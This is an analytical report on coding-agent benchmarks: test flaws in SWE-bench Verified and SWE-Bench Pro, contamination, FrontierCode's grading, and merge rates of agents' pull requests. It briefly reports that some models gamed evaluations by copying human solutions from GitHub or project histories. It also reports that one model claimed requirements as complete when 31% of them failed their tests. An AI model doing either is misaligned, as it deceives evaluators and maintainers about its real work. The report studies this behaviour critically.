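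METR (2026) had already warned in January that many people overstated the precision of its horizons. It also explained that a horizon describes the amount of human work in a task, not how long an AI system can work independently, which is a common misreading.

METR published its latest position on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend has continued. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

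Progress was less impressive on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the pattern of the merge study, but they concern research judgment, not code quality. METR had not listed a repeat of the merge study among its notes by mid-November, so it still had no merge-rate trend for models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

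## OpenAI's audits find tests that reject correct code (February to July 2026)

METR's merge rates depend on the benchmark's tests as well as on the maintainers, because METR assumed maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. On 23 February 2026, two weeks before METR published, OpenAI reported that many of those tests reject correct code. It also reported that leading models had been trained on some of the answers, and it stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified.

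### The February audit

Progress on the benchmark had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

OpenAI found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 problems (35.5% of the 138), the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular fix. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour not specified in the issue. The other seven had various faults.

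A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows what a narrow test does. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, and the issue complains that this tool ignores type hints, the notes in which programmers declare what kind of value a variable holds. The human contributor fixed this with a new helper function and named it `get_annotation`. The hidden tests begin by importing that function:

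`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

The name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent calls its helper something else, Python stops at this line with an import error and runs none of the tests in the file. The patch fails even if it draws every diagram correctly. This task passed both SWE-bench's original filters and OpenAI's 2024 screening.

The example of a wide test comes from SymPy. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a*, so `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` leaves out 0. An agent can fix this by adding a check for that case. But the original pull request resolved three issues, and it also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The benchmark took its description from one issue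 and its tests from all three. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

A maintainer could well merge either kind of patch. Pylint's users don't care what a helper function is called, and SymPy's maintainers could accept a fix for one bug while leaving two others open.

### How much of the benchmark is flawed

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. That is a minimum, since some of the 362 unaudited problems may also be flawed. The 59.4% rate shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark, because unfair tests are bound to be more common among the problems that a strong model keeps failing.

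In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, judged 14 of them invalid and extrapolated from that sample. They judged harshly to get an upper bound, yet OpenAI's minimum is well above that bound. OpenAI's six reviewers per problem probably caught faults that a smaller team missed.

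In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to check all 500 tasks. Each model read the issue and the tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task was flagged as too strict only if both models judged that some correct fix would fail. On tasks already labeled through human reviews or agents' results, this method caught 89% of the tasks that were too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). According to the paper's counts for each project, the three projects in METR's study have 22 flagged tasks out of 95, also 23%.

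Because the flags were only opinions, Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the disputed requirements, then reran 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best public entries. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests. But loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the original test was fair. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected missed something the original test had rightly covered. The 61% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of these failed patches that were correct.

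### What this does to METR's gap

METR found that the grader rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues. This sample is small, so OpenAI's audit is a useful second source.

Let *f* be the share of failed patches that maintainers would merge. Failed patches make up about 42.4% of all attempts in METR's study. Dividing by the golden baseline of 0.68, as before, gives

adjusted gap = 24.2 − (42.4 ÷ 0.68) × *f* = 24.2 − 62.4*f*

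The gap closes only when *f* reaches 39%, about twice the 19% that METR's small sample can't exclude.

Estimating *f* from OpenAI's figures takes four assumptions:

- METR's 95 tasks are flawed as often as OpenAI's minimum for the whole benchmark, 16.4%.
- Every attempt at a flawed task failed the grader.
- Of those failed attempts, 55% were correct. This is Aggarwal and Hu's result counted over all 2,434 failures on flagged tasks, including patches that broke something else.
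- Maintainers would accept the correct ones as often as they accepted the agents' passing patches, which is 58% after adjustment.

The adjusted merge rate then rises by 16.4 × 0.55 × 0.58, or about 5 points. The table shows how this increase changes with the last two assumptions.

| Failed patches on flawed tasks | Adjusted merge rate | Gap below the published score |
|---|---|---|
| None could be merged (METR's rule) | 33% | 24 points |
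| 55% correct, accepted as often as passing AI patches | 39% | 19 points |
| All correct, accepted as often as passing AI patches | 43% | 15 points |
| All correct, accepted as often as human fixes | 50% | 8 points |

The second row is the most plausible. The last row is implausible because it requires the agents to have solved every flawed task as cleanly as a person would. The true number of flawed tasks may be higher than OpenAI's minimum, which would narrow the gap further, but agents do pass some flawed tasks and looser tests let some wrong patches through, which would widen it. Aggarwal and Hu's direct count gives a similar figure. If every patch that passed the looser tests counted as a success, the median entry would solve 45 more tasks, or 9% of the benchmark, which at the 58% acceptance rate is again about 5 points.

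This estimate is consistent with METR's own check. It implies that maintainers would merge about 8% of failed patches, and at that rate a sample of 27 failed patches would contain at most one that they would merge about a third of the time.

On the same assumptions, however, repairing the tests would widen the gap between the grader pass rate and the adjusted merge rate to about 28 points, because the pass rate would rise by 9 points and the merge rate by only 5. Unfair tests lower the published score, which happens to offset part of its overstatement of how much code maintainers would merge.

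### The refusals of passing patches still stand

These findings don't change the share of passing patches that maintainers refused, because METR left failed patches out of that calculation. Even if maintainers would have merged all of the roughly 200 failed patches, they would still have refused about 160 of the 265 that passed.

So the audit weakens claims about how many of the benchmark's tasks an agent could resolve to a maintainer's satisfaction, but not METR's headline finding.

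The same benchmark can be both too strict and too lenient because each set of tests checks only a few points, and the contributor who wrote it had one fix in mind. The tests can require details that the issue leaves open and fail to check parts of what it asks for. Both errors are large on SWE-bench Verified. The stronger SWE-ABS tests removed an average of about 73 solved tasks from each of 30 leading entries, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would add about 45 to a typical leading entry. These errors partly cancel in the total score, so a score can be roughly right even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

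### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a new `edit_only` parameter, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the human fix, the tests and 15 turns to try different approaches. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the answers contained, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three questioned models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

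One of those tasks was the Django username bug. Given only the task's identifier, Gemini produced the corrected pattern ending in `\Z` and the exact line numbers of the change. Its version of the issue was less accurate, because it began the suggested pattern with `^`, as in the code Django merged, instead of the `\A` in the original report.

OpenAI overstates another example when it says GPT-5.2 produced the exact human fix for a Django login task. The fix makes the code stop early if the username or password is missing. GPT-5.2 recalled the right condition but put it a few lines too early, before Django looks for a username supplied under another name, such as an email address. That patch would lock out anyone who logs in that way. A model can evidently have seen an answer and still fail to reproduce a working version.

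These examples show that the models had been exposed to the benchmark, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this raised their scores. It said that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it because they knew details that the tests require but the issue omits. The pylint task is a likely example, since an agent that fixes the bug may still fail the tests if it doesn't remember `get_annotation`.

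Contamination probably raises merge rates as well as pass rates. A patch recalled from the project's history will look like code its maintainers have already accepted, so they may reject fewer passing patches than they would on new issues. The gap between the two rates could grow or shrink depending on what the model remembers, since a function's name helps mainly with the grader but the whole fix helps with maintainers too. OpenAI did not probe the models whose patches METR used, so nobody knows how strongly contamination affected the study.

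### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training rather than better programming. It urged other developers to stop reporting them and to use SWE-Bench Pro until better tests existed. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Its tasks are longer, and each comes with written requirements and interface details, which ought to prevent failures like the one in pylint. OpenAI's probes had found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

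Objections began the next day with *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It described an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude, which found that the tests often barely checked the requested feature. In one task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests required a wrong answer. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so a check for "is not one of" should return true, but the test expected false.

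In July, OpenAI confirmed that the benchmark had serious problems. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents based on OpenAI's Codex coding tool then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers judged each task from the problem statement, tests and human fix before seeing the automated analysis.

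The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarized the two figures as about 30%. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so this estimate leaves out any broken tasks that the filter missed. But engineers who see only suspicious tasks may be quicker to find fault, which would raise the estimate.

Some tests required unstated details, and some prompts left out requirements or suggested the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this last fault to be the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review, so agents may be worse at noticing what a test fails to check.

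Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. Models must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the answer. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

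### Repairing the tasks

In October, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI released a corrected version, in which they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89 (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). Those 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, far more than OpenAI's 30%, but about half of the changes dealt with the grading software or the environment in which the code runs. Another 141 tasks had tests for something the instructions never mentioned. Inadequate tests were the main fault in only 34 tasks, including one whose tests would pass a function that always returned false.

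The team usually repaired the instructions and left the tests unchanged. An engineer who had not seen the original task then had to write a passing solution from the new instructions. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had gone unsolved by every agent tested on the old version. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. Dan and colleagues also blocked internet access after finding that one model had copied human solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had "solved". With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them.

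Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks. This is good evidence that many of the earlier failures came from faulty tasks, though blocking the internet does not remove what a model memorized in training. The repaired instructions also include details that real issues often leave to the programmer.

OpenAI hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks from scratch instead of extracting them from old pull requests. That should reduce contamination, but it won't guarantee fair tests. *TestJack* (2026) found unstated requirements in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose creators wrote and reviewed their own prompts.

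### Publishing the evidence behind a score

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. Each score would come with the results of any task review, the unstated details that the tests require, the precautions against leaked answers, and a second score on the cleanest tasks. Companies would have to do the same for their internal benchmarks, which outsiders currently cannot check.

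AI developers already disclose some of this. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mention signs of memorization in footnotes to their announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, though both still feature the scores prominently. Cost is no longer much of a reason to leave out the rest, at least for a first pass, since Aggarwal and Hu spent $94 on the model calls that judged every task in SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. A harder problem is that a public list of hidden requirements could end up in training data, so benchmark maintainers might have to retire the tasks before releasing one.

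SWE-bench Verified is already public, so that objection hardly applies to it. But Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published both audits' findings without labeling the individual tasks. With those labels, METR could exclude the flawed tasks from its 95 tasks and recalculate the gap directly, instead of assuming how many are flawed.

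## New benchmarks that ask whether code could be merged (June to December 2026)

Better tests would make a benchmark fairer but would still miss most of the quality problems that METR's maintainers raised. In June 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to measure whether a project would merge an agent's patch. Lu and colleagues cite METR's result as one reason for building it. FrontierCode provides scores for models released long after the five that METR studied.

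### Maintainers write the tasks and the criteria

More than 20 open-source developers wrote the original 150 tasks for 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They chose the work by hand, from chains of pull requests or from requests they wrote themselves. The agent receives a description about a third as long as one in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style.

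METR told its maintainers to overlook missing tests, but agents in FrontierCode are told to write tests and are graded on them. They also get the kind of instructions that METR thought could fix many quality problems.

For each task the maintainer lists the criteria that a patch should meet. Some are blockers, faults that would stop a merge in code review. They include wrong behaviour, but also poor performance or changes to unrelated code. The other criteria cover qualities such as readability. The score for one attempt is

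score = 0, if the patch fails any blocker

score = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight, if it passes them all

Cognition runs each model five times at each level of reasoning effort, averages the five, and reports the level at which the model did best. It also calculates a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker.

A model's score can be close to its pass rate. Cognition (2026) reported on 30 June that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.8% on all 150 tasks, with a pass rate of 57.6%. Patches that cleared the blockers therefore earned an average of about 93% of the available marks (53.8 ÷ 57.6), and nearly all of the model's lost marks came from blockers.

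### How the software grades a patch

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. It then has to use this function for every warning in the project.

Hidden tests check behaviour, much as they do in SWE-bench. Here they could run the program without its `--verbose` option and check that the warning still appears. The grader can also run commands that build the project and check its formatting, and any error counts as a failure. METR's maintainers did not have such checks.

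The grader then runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail, because a test that passes before the fix can't show that the fix works. Real projects often don't enforce this rule. *Merged, Not Measured* examined 30 merged performance fixes by coding agents and found that the tests merged with them mostly passed on the unfixed code. But the check is easy to satisfy, because any test that calls `LOG_WARNING()` fails on the old code, where the function doesn't exist.

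Scope limits specify which files the patch may change and how many lines it may add. A language model can enforce finer limits, such as keeping a change inside one function. Maintainers have to set these limits task by task because a tight limit would be unfair in the warning task, where the agent must edit every place that prints a warning.

When a task leaves the agent free to choose names or wording, a language model edits the tests or the agent's code until the two fit together, and the grader then runs the adapted tests. This would have helped with the pylint task and its unstated `get_annotation`. But the model may also edit away a real fault, as happened when Aggarwal and Hu forced a model to loosen tests that seemed fair. Lu and colleagues say their tool changes only superficial details, but they don't report how often it goes wrong.

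A language model also judges quality, by comparing the agent's changes with a written criterion and giving a score that must reach a set threshold. The warning task shows what a quality criterion can catch. Some of the project's warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function. In simplified form:

`LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n" << "Second line\n";`

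Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it:

`LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"; std::cerr << "Second line\n";`

`std::cerr` is the C++ name for standard error, so both versions print the same text and no test of the output could distinguish them. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line would go to the file and the second would still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this criterion a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

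The objection is sensible, but zero is a harsh score for a problem that would take a few minutes to fix. FrontierCode scores the patch the same as one that doesn't compile, while one of METR's maintainers could have rejected it and still rated it 90% of the way to a merge.

A zero also doesn't show whether the code worked. METR's main result was the share of test-passing patches that maintainers rejected. FrontierCode's published scores include no equivalent figure, because its blockers cover both behaviour and quality. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether agents can act like senior engineers, records a verdict for every criterion, so others can separate behaviour from quality. More than half of its must-pass criteria concern something other than working code, such as whether the agent flagged a risk. The strongest agents pass about half of their attempts. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-bench requires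 both correctness and good taste, and four leading models tie on it at 34.7%.

### Scores on the first version

Cognition reported its June results for three sets of tasks: Diamond (the 50 hardest), Main (the 100 hardest, including Diamond) and Extended (all 150). Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three, with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

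Because the sets overlap, we can subtract to get scores on three separate groups of 50 tasks. For example, Opus 4.8's average on the Main tasks outside Diamond is (34.3 × 100 − 13.4 × 50) ÷ 50, or about 55%. The table compares Opus 4.8 with Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in June.

| Tasks in version 1.0 (derived) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
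| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% |

These figures are approximate, since a model's best effort level may differ between sets. They still show that the headline score depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because the same model earns about an eighth of the marks on the hardest tasks and most of them on the easiest. Cognition does not say whether it ranked difficulty by how badly models did. If it did, the low Diamond scores are partly a result of that selection.

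### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

Version 1.1 kept the Main and Extended sets. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it allows ordinary internet use but gives zero to runs that looked up a solution. Because of the revision, Opus 4.8's 34.3% in June can't be compared directly with later scores on Main.

Version 2.0 followed on 27 October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks that come from 55% more projects, include security patches and have 43% more blocking criteria. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1.

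| Model | Version 1.1, Main | Version 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

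The extra blockers alone would lower every score. Suppose that blockers fail independently, that the new ones are as hard as the old, and that the score is close to the pass rate. A model that clears all the old blockers with probability *s* would then clear 43% more blockers with probability *s*^1.43. This predicts about 42% for Opus 5.5 and 41% for GPT-6 Astra, a little below their actual scores. It predicts 31% for Kimi K3, which scored 17.7%. The calculation is crude, because faults tend to occur together and the tasks also changed, but it suggests that the two leaders scored lower mostly because there were more blockers, while the other models also struggled with the larger and less explicit tasks.

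Some of the new criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. The prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and a thorough agent is expected to fix both. OpenAI had called tests unfair when they checked for behaviour that the issue didn't specify. Cognition considers such a requirement fair if an agent could infer it from the instructions and the code. This standard is closer to how maintainers think, but reasonable people will disagree about what an agent should have inferred, especially when the benchmark also penalizes it for changing too much.

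Scores within version 1.1 offer some evidence on whether newer models write more mergeable code, a question METR could not settle with five models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports an increase from 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 42.0% for Cognition's SWE-1.7 to 50.0% for SWE-2. Grok did not improve between versions 4.6 and 4.7. With only 100 tasks, differences of a few points could be due to chance, though running every model on the same tasks reduces this problem. The scores suggest that models continued to improve in 2026, but they can't be compared directly with METR's results.

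### A standard that real projects may not apply

FrontierCode's maintainers decide in advance what would make a patch acceptable, and software applies their criteria, whereas METR's reviewers read each patch. Every model is therefore judged by the same standard, and Cognition can test a new model without asking anyone to review hundreds of patches. But a maintainer who reads the patch can notice a fault that nobody anticipated, or accept an unusual solution that breaks a criterion for good reason.

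Cognition tries to find such cases before it uses a task. The task's author writes a deliberately lazy or wrong solution and tries to get it past the grader, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. The author must also write four solutions that should earn a range of scores from 0 to 100%. For a random subset of tasks, Cognition's researchers write solutions themselves to check that the grading is fair.

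Cognition has not published a score for those human attempts, so FrontierCode has no counterpart to METR's golden baseline. Opus 5.5's 45.5% would be two-thirds of the human level if experienced contributors met the criteria only 68% of the time, the rate at which METR's reviewers accepted human fixes, but less than half if they nearly always met them.

The fixes that projects merged could supply part of a baseline, but Cognition often did not keep them as its reference solutions. In version 2.0, the reference differs from the merged fix in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0. Reviewers frequently found that the merged code mishandled unusual cases. In one task, an agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the project.

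When the reference differs from the merged fix, the merged fix wouldn't necessarily fail, because the reference may combine several pull requests or include an improvement that no blocker requires. But some merged fixes probably would fail, so the criteria seem to describe what maintainers think they should accept after 40 hours of thought, rather than what they accept on an ordinary working day. *Merged, Not Measured* shows how much the two can differ. Of its 30 merged performance fixes, nine either brought no significant speed-up on the main workload or slowed it down, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover.

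People who depend on the code have good reason to want the higher standard. But a score of 45.5% under that standard doesn't mean maintainers would merge 45.5% of an agent's patches, since a busy maintainer would probably merge more. Cognition could measure the difference by running the original merged fixes through its grader.

### Cognition's own interest

Cognition sells coding agents and ranks its own model on its own benchmark, FrontierCode. When it released SWE-2 in September, it offered the model in Devin and advertised its 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 as within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a 64% lower cost. Cognition keeps the benchmark's tasks private. This helps keep the answers out of training data, which SWE-bench Verified failed to do, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the tasks are fair. Epoch AI's list of FrontierCode results is not an independent check, because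 Epoch takes them from Cognition's leaderboard.

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth of the eight models in the company's ranking when version 2.0 came out. Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained further to make SWE-2, fell just as far, so the drop is not good evidence that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the earlier tasks. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0, so the benefit of the further training carried over to the new tasks.

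FrontierCode's claim about accuracy is harder to assess, because Lu and colleagues describe the same figure in two ways in the June announcement. They write in one place that FrontierCode has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks, counting false negatives as well as false positives. These claims are not equivalent, because a stricter grader could reduce false positives while rejecting more good patches. Even the narrower claim sets a low standard, because it compares FrontierCode with SWE-Bench Pro, whose faults OpenAI confirmed a month later.

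### Finishing the whole assignment

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark in which the agent has to find out what to build, which FrontierCode still specifies. It has 101 assignments, each in a different real codebase, and places the agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues who each know only part of what is needed. The agent starts from a handoff note. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026) reports that the note averages a little over 200 words and that the essential requirements are spread across six colleagues on average. The agent has to question them, resolve contradictions and write the code. Hidden tests then grade the result.

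The two leading models on SWE-CoWork passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. GPT-6 Astra completed eight assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven. The other nine models completed between 0% and 1%, according to *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU.

Part of the difference arises because a model must meet every requirement to complete an assignment. If each assignment had five or six requirements and a model met each one independently 63% of the time, it would complete only about 8% of assignments. A model can therefore fail an assignment even if most of its work is right.

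When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start, the share of these tests that they passed rose by about 16 points, but neither model's completion rate changed. On the same simple assumption, GPT-6 Astra's rate should have risen to more than a quarter. Almost every assignment must have contained something the models could not build, or did not check, even with the full instructions.

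Xuan traces the losses through Opus 5.5's work. On average, it took 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it did not follow up when someone put off answering. Of the requirements it reported as completed, 31% failed their tests. These false reports would be a particular problem for a maintainer, who would have to find the gaps during review.

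SWE-CoWork's simulated office may be harder or easier than a real one. *CoworkerBench* (2026) notes that the simulated colleagues answer questions that supply enough context, while a real colleague might answer a vaguer question or ignore a good one. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, points out that the study can't show how often agents would fail when working with real people and deadlines. Because SWE-CoWork grades only with tests, even a completed assignment might not be fit to merge.

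Other new tests show the same contrast between partial and complete work. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026), which uses mature company codebases, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.1% but fully delivered only six of 43 requests. Faisal reports that agents tested by the payments company Stripe on payment integrations also averaged 78.1%, with 29.4% of runs passing every required check. In *Take It From Here* (2026), which has agents take over projects already under way, GPT-6 Astra delivered everything required on four of 37 targets.

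However, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of 56 simulated workdays in *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), a test of general office work in a simulated company, although 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. A workday counted as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and did nothing prohibited. The tasks differ too much from SWE-CoWork's to show that the newer model would also complete more software assignments.

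### Private code and real work

METR could not say how agents would do on code they had never seen in training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) addresses this with ten tasks from private codebases, licensed from the companies that use them. In one task, every invoice is going out without tax. The agent must apply the right rule for each business, leave exempt customers untaxed, and report each settled sale to the tax authority's service.

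Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and harness on Real-SWE, running each of the ten tasks eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, succeeding in 31 of its 80 runs (38.8%), followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. Eight runs show fairly well how reliably a model solves a given task, but ten tasks are too few to rank models that score so closely. The results support the view that private company work is still hard for agents. However, maintainers did not decide whether to accept the code, so Real-SWE does not measure how much of the agents' working code a company would refuse.

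Epoch AI came closer to METR's approach by having people judge the output, though mostly on work other than code. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, graded by the standards it expects of its own staff. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six models all fell short of the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

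## Merge rates in real projects, and what reviewers' feedback changes (2025–2026)

The maintainers in METR's study judged first attempts at code they would never have to maintain. In live projects, maintainers have to maintain the code they merge, but somebody has usually had a chance to correct it first. Several studies have tracked agents' pull requests in live projects, and some found merge rates above 80%, compared with METR's adjusted 33%.

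### What projects do with agents' pull requests

The best-known record is AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents made on GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan built it by searching for traces such as an agent's account name (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). By June 2025 it held 456,535 pull requests from five agents. They compared the 7,122 from projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) with 6,628 human pull requests from the same group of projects.

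The projects had merged 76.8% of the human pull requests, 65.3% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 48.9% from Devin and 38.2% from GitHub Copilot. Part of this gap exists because projects had neither merged nor refused about 30% of Copilot's pull requests, which were presumably still open. Among the pull requests that projects had either merged or refused, the merge rates were 83% for people, 75% for Codex and 54% for Copilot.

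Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, matched 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had written without it, in the same 157 projects. The projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) is the largest recent study. It covers infrastructure code, the files that set up servers, networks and access permissions, and examined 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. It separated "disclosed" agent pull requests, which an agent's account opened or which carry an agent's signature, from "silent" ones, where only the commits show that an agent took part.

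| Study | Agent pull requests | Agents' merge rate | People's merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (AIDev) | 7,122 in popular projects | 38% to 65%, depending on the agent | 77% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 567 made with Claude Code | 84% | 91% |
| Barrak and colleagues, silent | 27,842 | 87% | 79% |
| Barrak and colleagues, disclosed | 10,779 | 76% | 79% |

Within individual projects, maintainers merged silent agent pull requests 4 percentage points less often than human ones, and disclosed agent pull requests about 10 points less often. Silent ones appear to do better than human ones across all projects because developers tend to use agents in projects that merge most pull requests anyway. Human pull requests had a merge rate of 86% in projects with silent agent contributions, compared with 76% elsewhere. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends comparing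 agents and people only within projects.

Merge rates are lower for bug fixes, which make up most of SWE-bench Verified. According to *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), projects with more than 100 stars rejected 46% of 3,225 fixes by four agents. *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects merged 57% of the agents' performance fixes they had decided on.

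### Why these rates can be so much higher than METR's

METR counted every attempt at every task, including about 200 that failed the tests. A developer who runs an agent at work can pick tasks that suit it and discard bad results before they reach GitHub.

Merge rates can be much higher if developers filter an agent's patches before submitting them. Suppose an agent produces 100 patches, of which 33 are fit to merge, as in METR's adjusted results. If the developer submits nine in ten of the good patches and one in ten of the bad ones, the project receives about 36 pull requests, of which about 30 are good. The merge rate would be about 82%, close to what Watanabe and colleagues found, even though the agent is no better than METR's.

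In Barrak and colleagues' data, projects merged 87% of Copilot pull requests when a developer had pushed the agent's commits, but 70% when the agent opened the pull request itself. The developer's checking may explain part of the gap, though the tasks and projects probably differed too.

Merge rates in live projects also include pull requests that were revised before they were merged. Watanabe and colleagues treated a merged pull request as unrevised if it contained a single commit. By that measure, 54.9% of the merged pull requests made with Claude Code were unrevised, compared with 58.5% of the human ones. Unrevised merges made up 46% of all the Claude Code pull requests in the study (261 of 567) and 53% of all the human ones (302 of 567).

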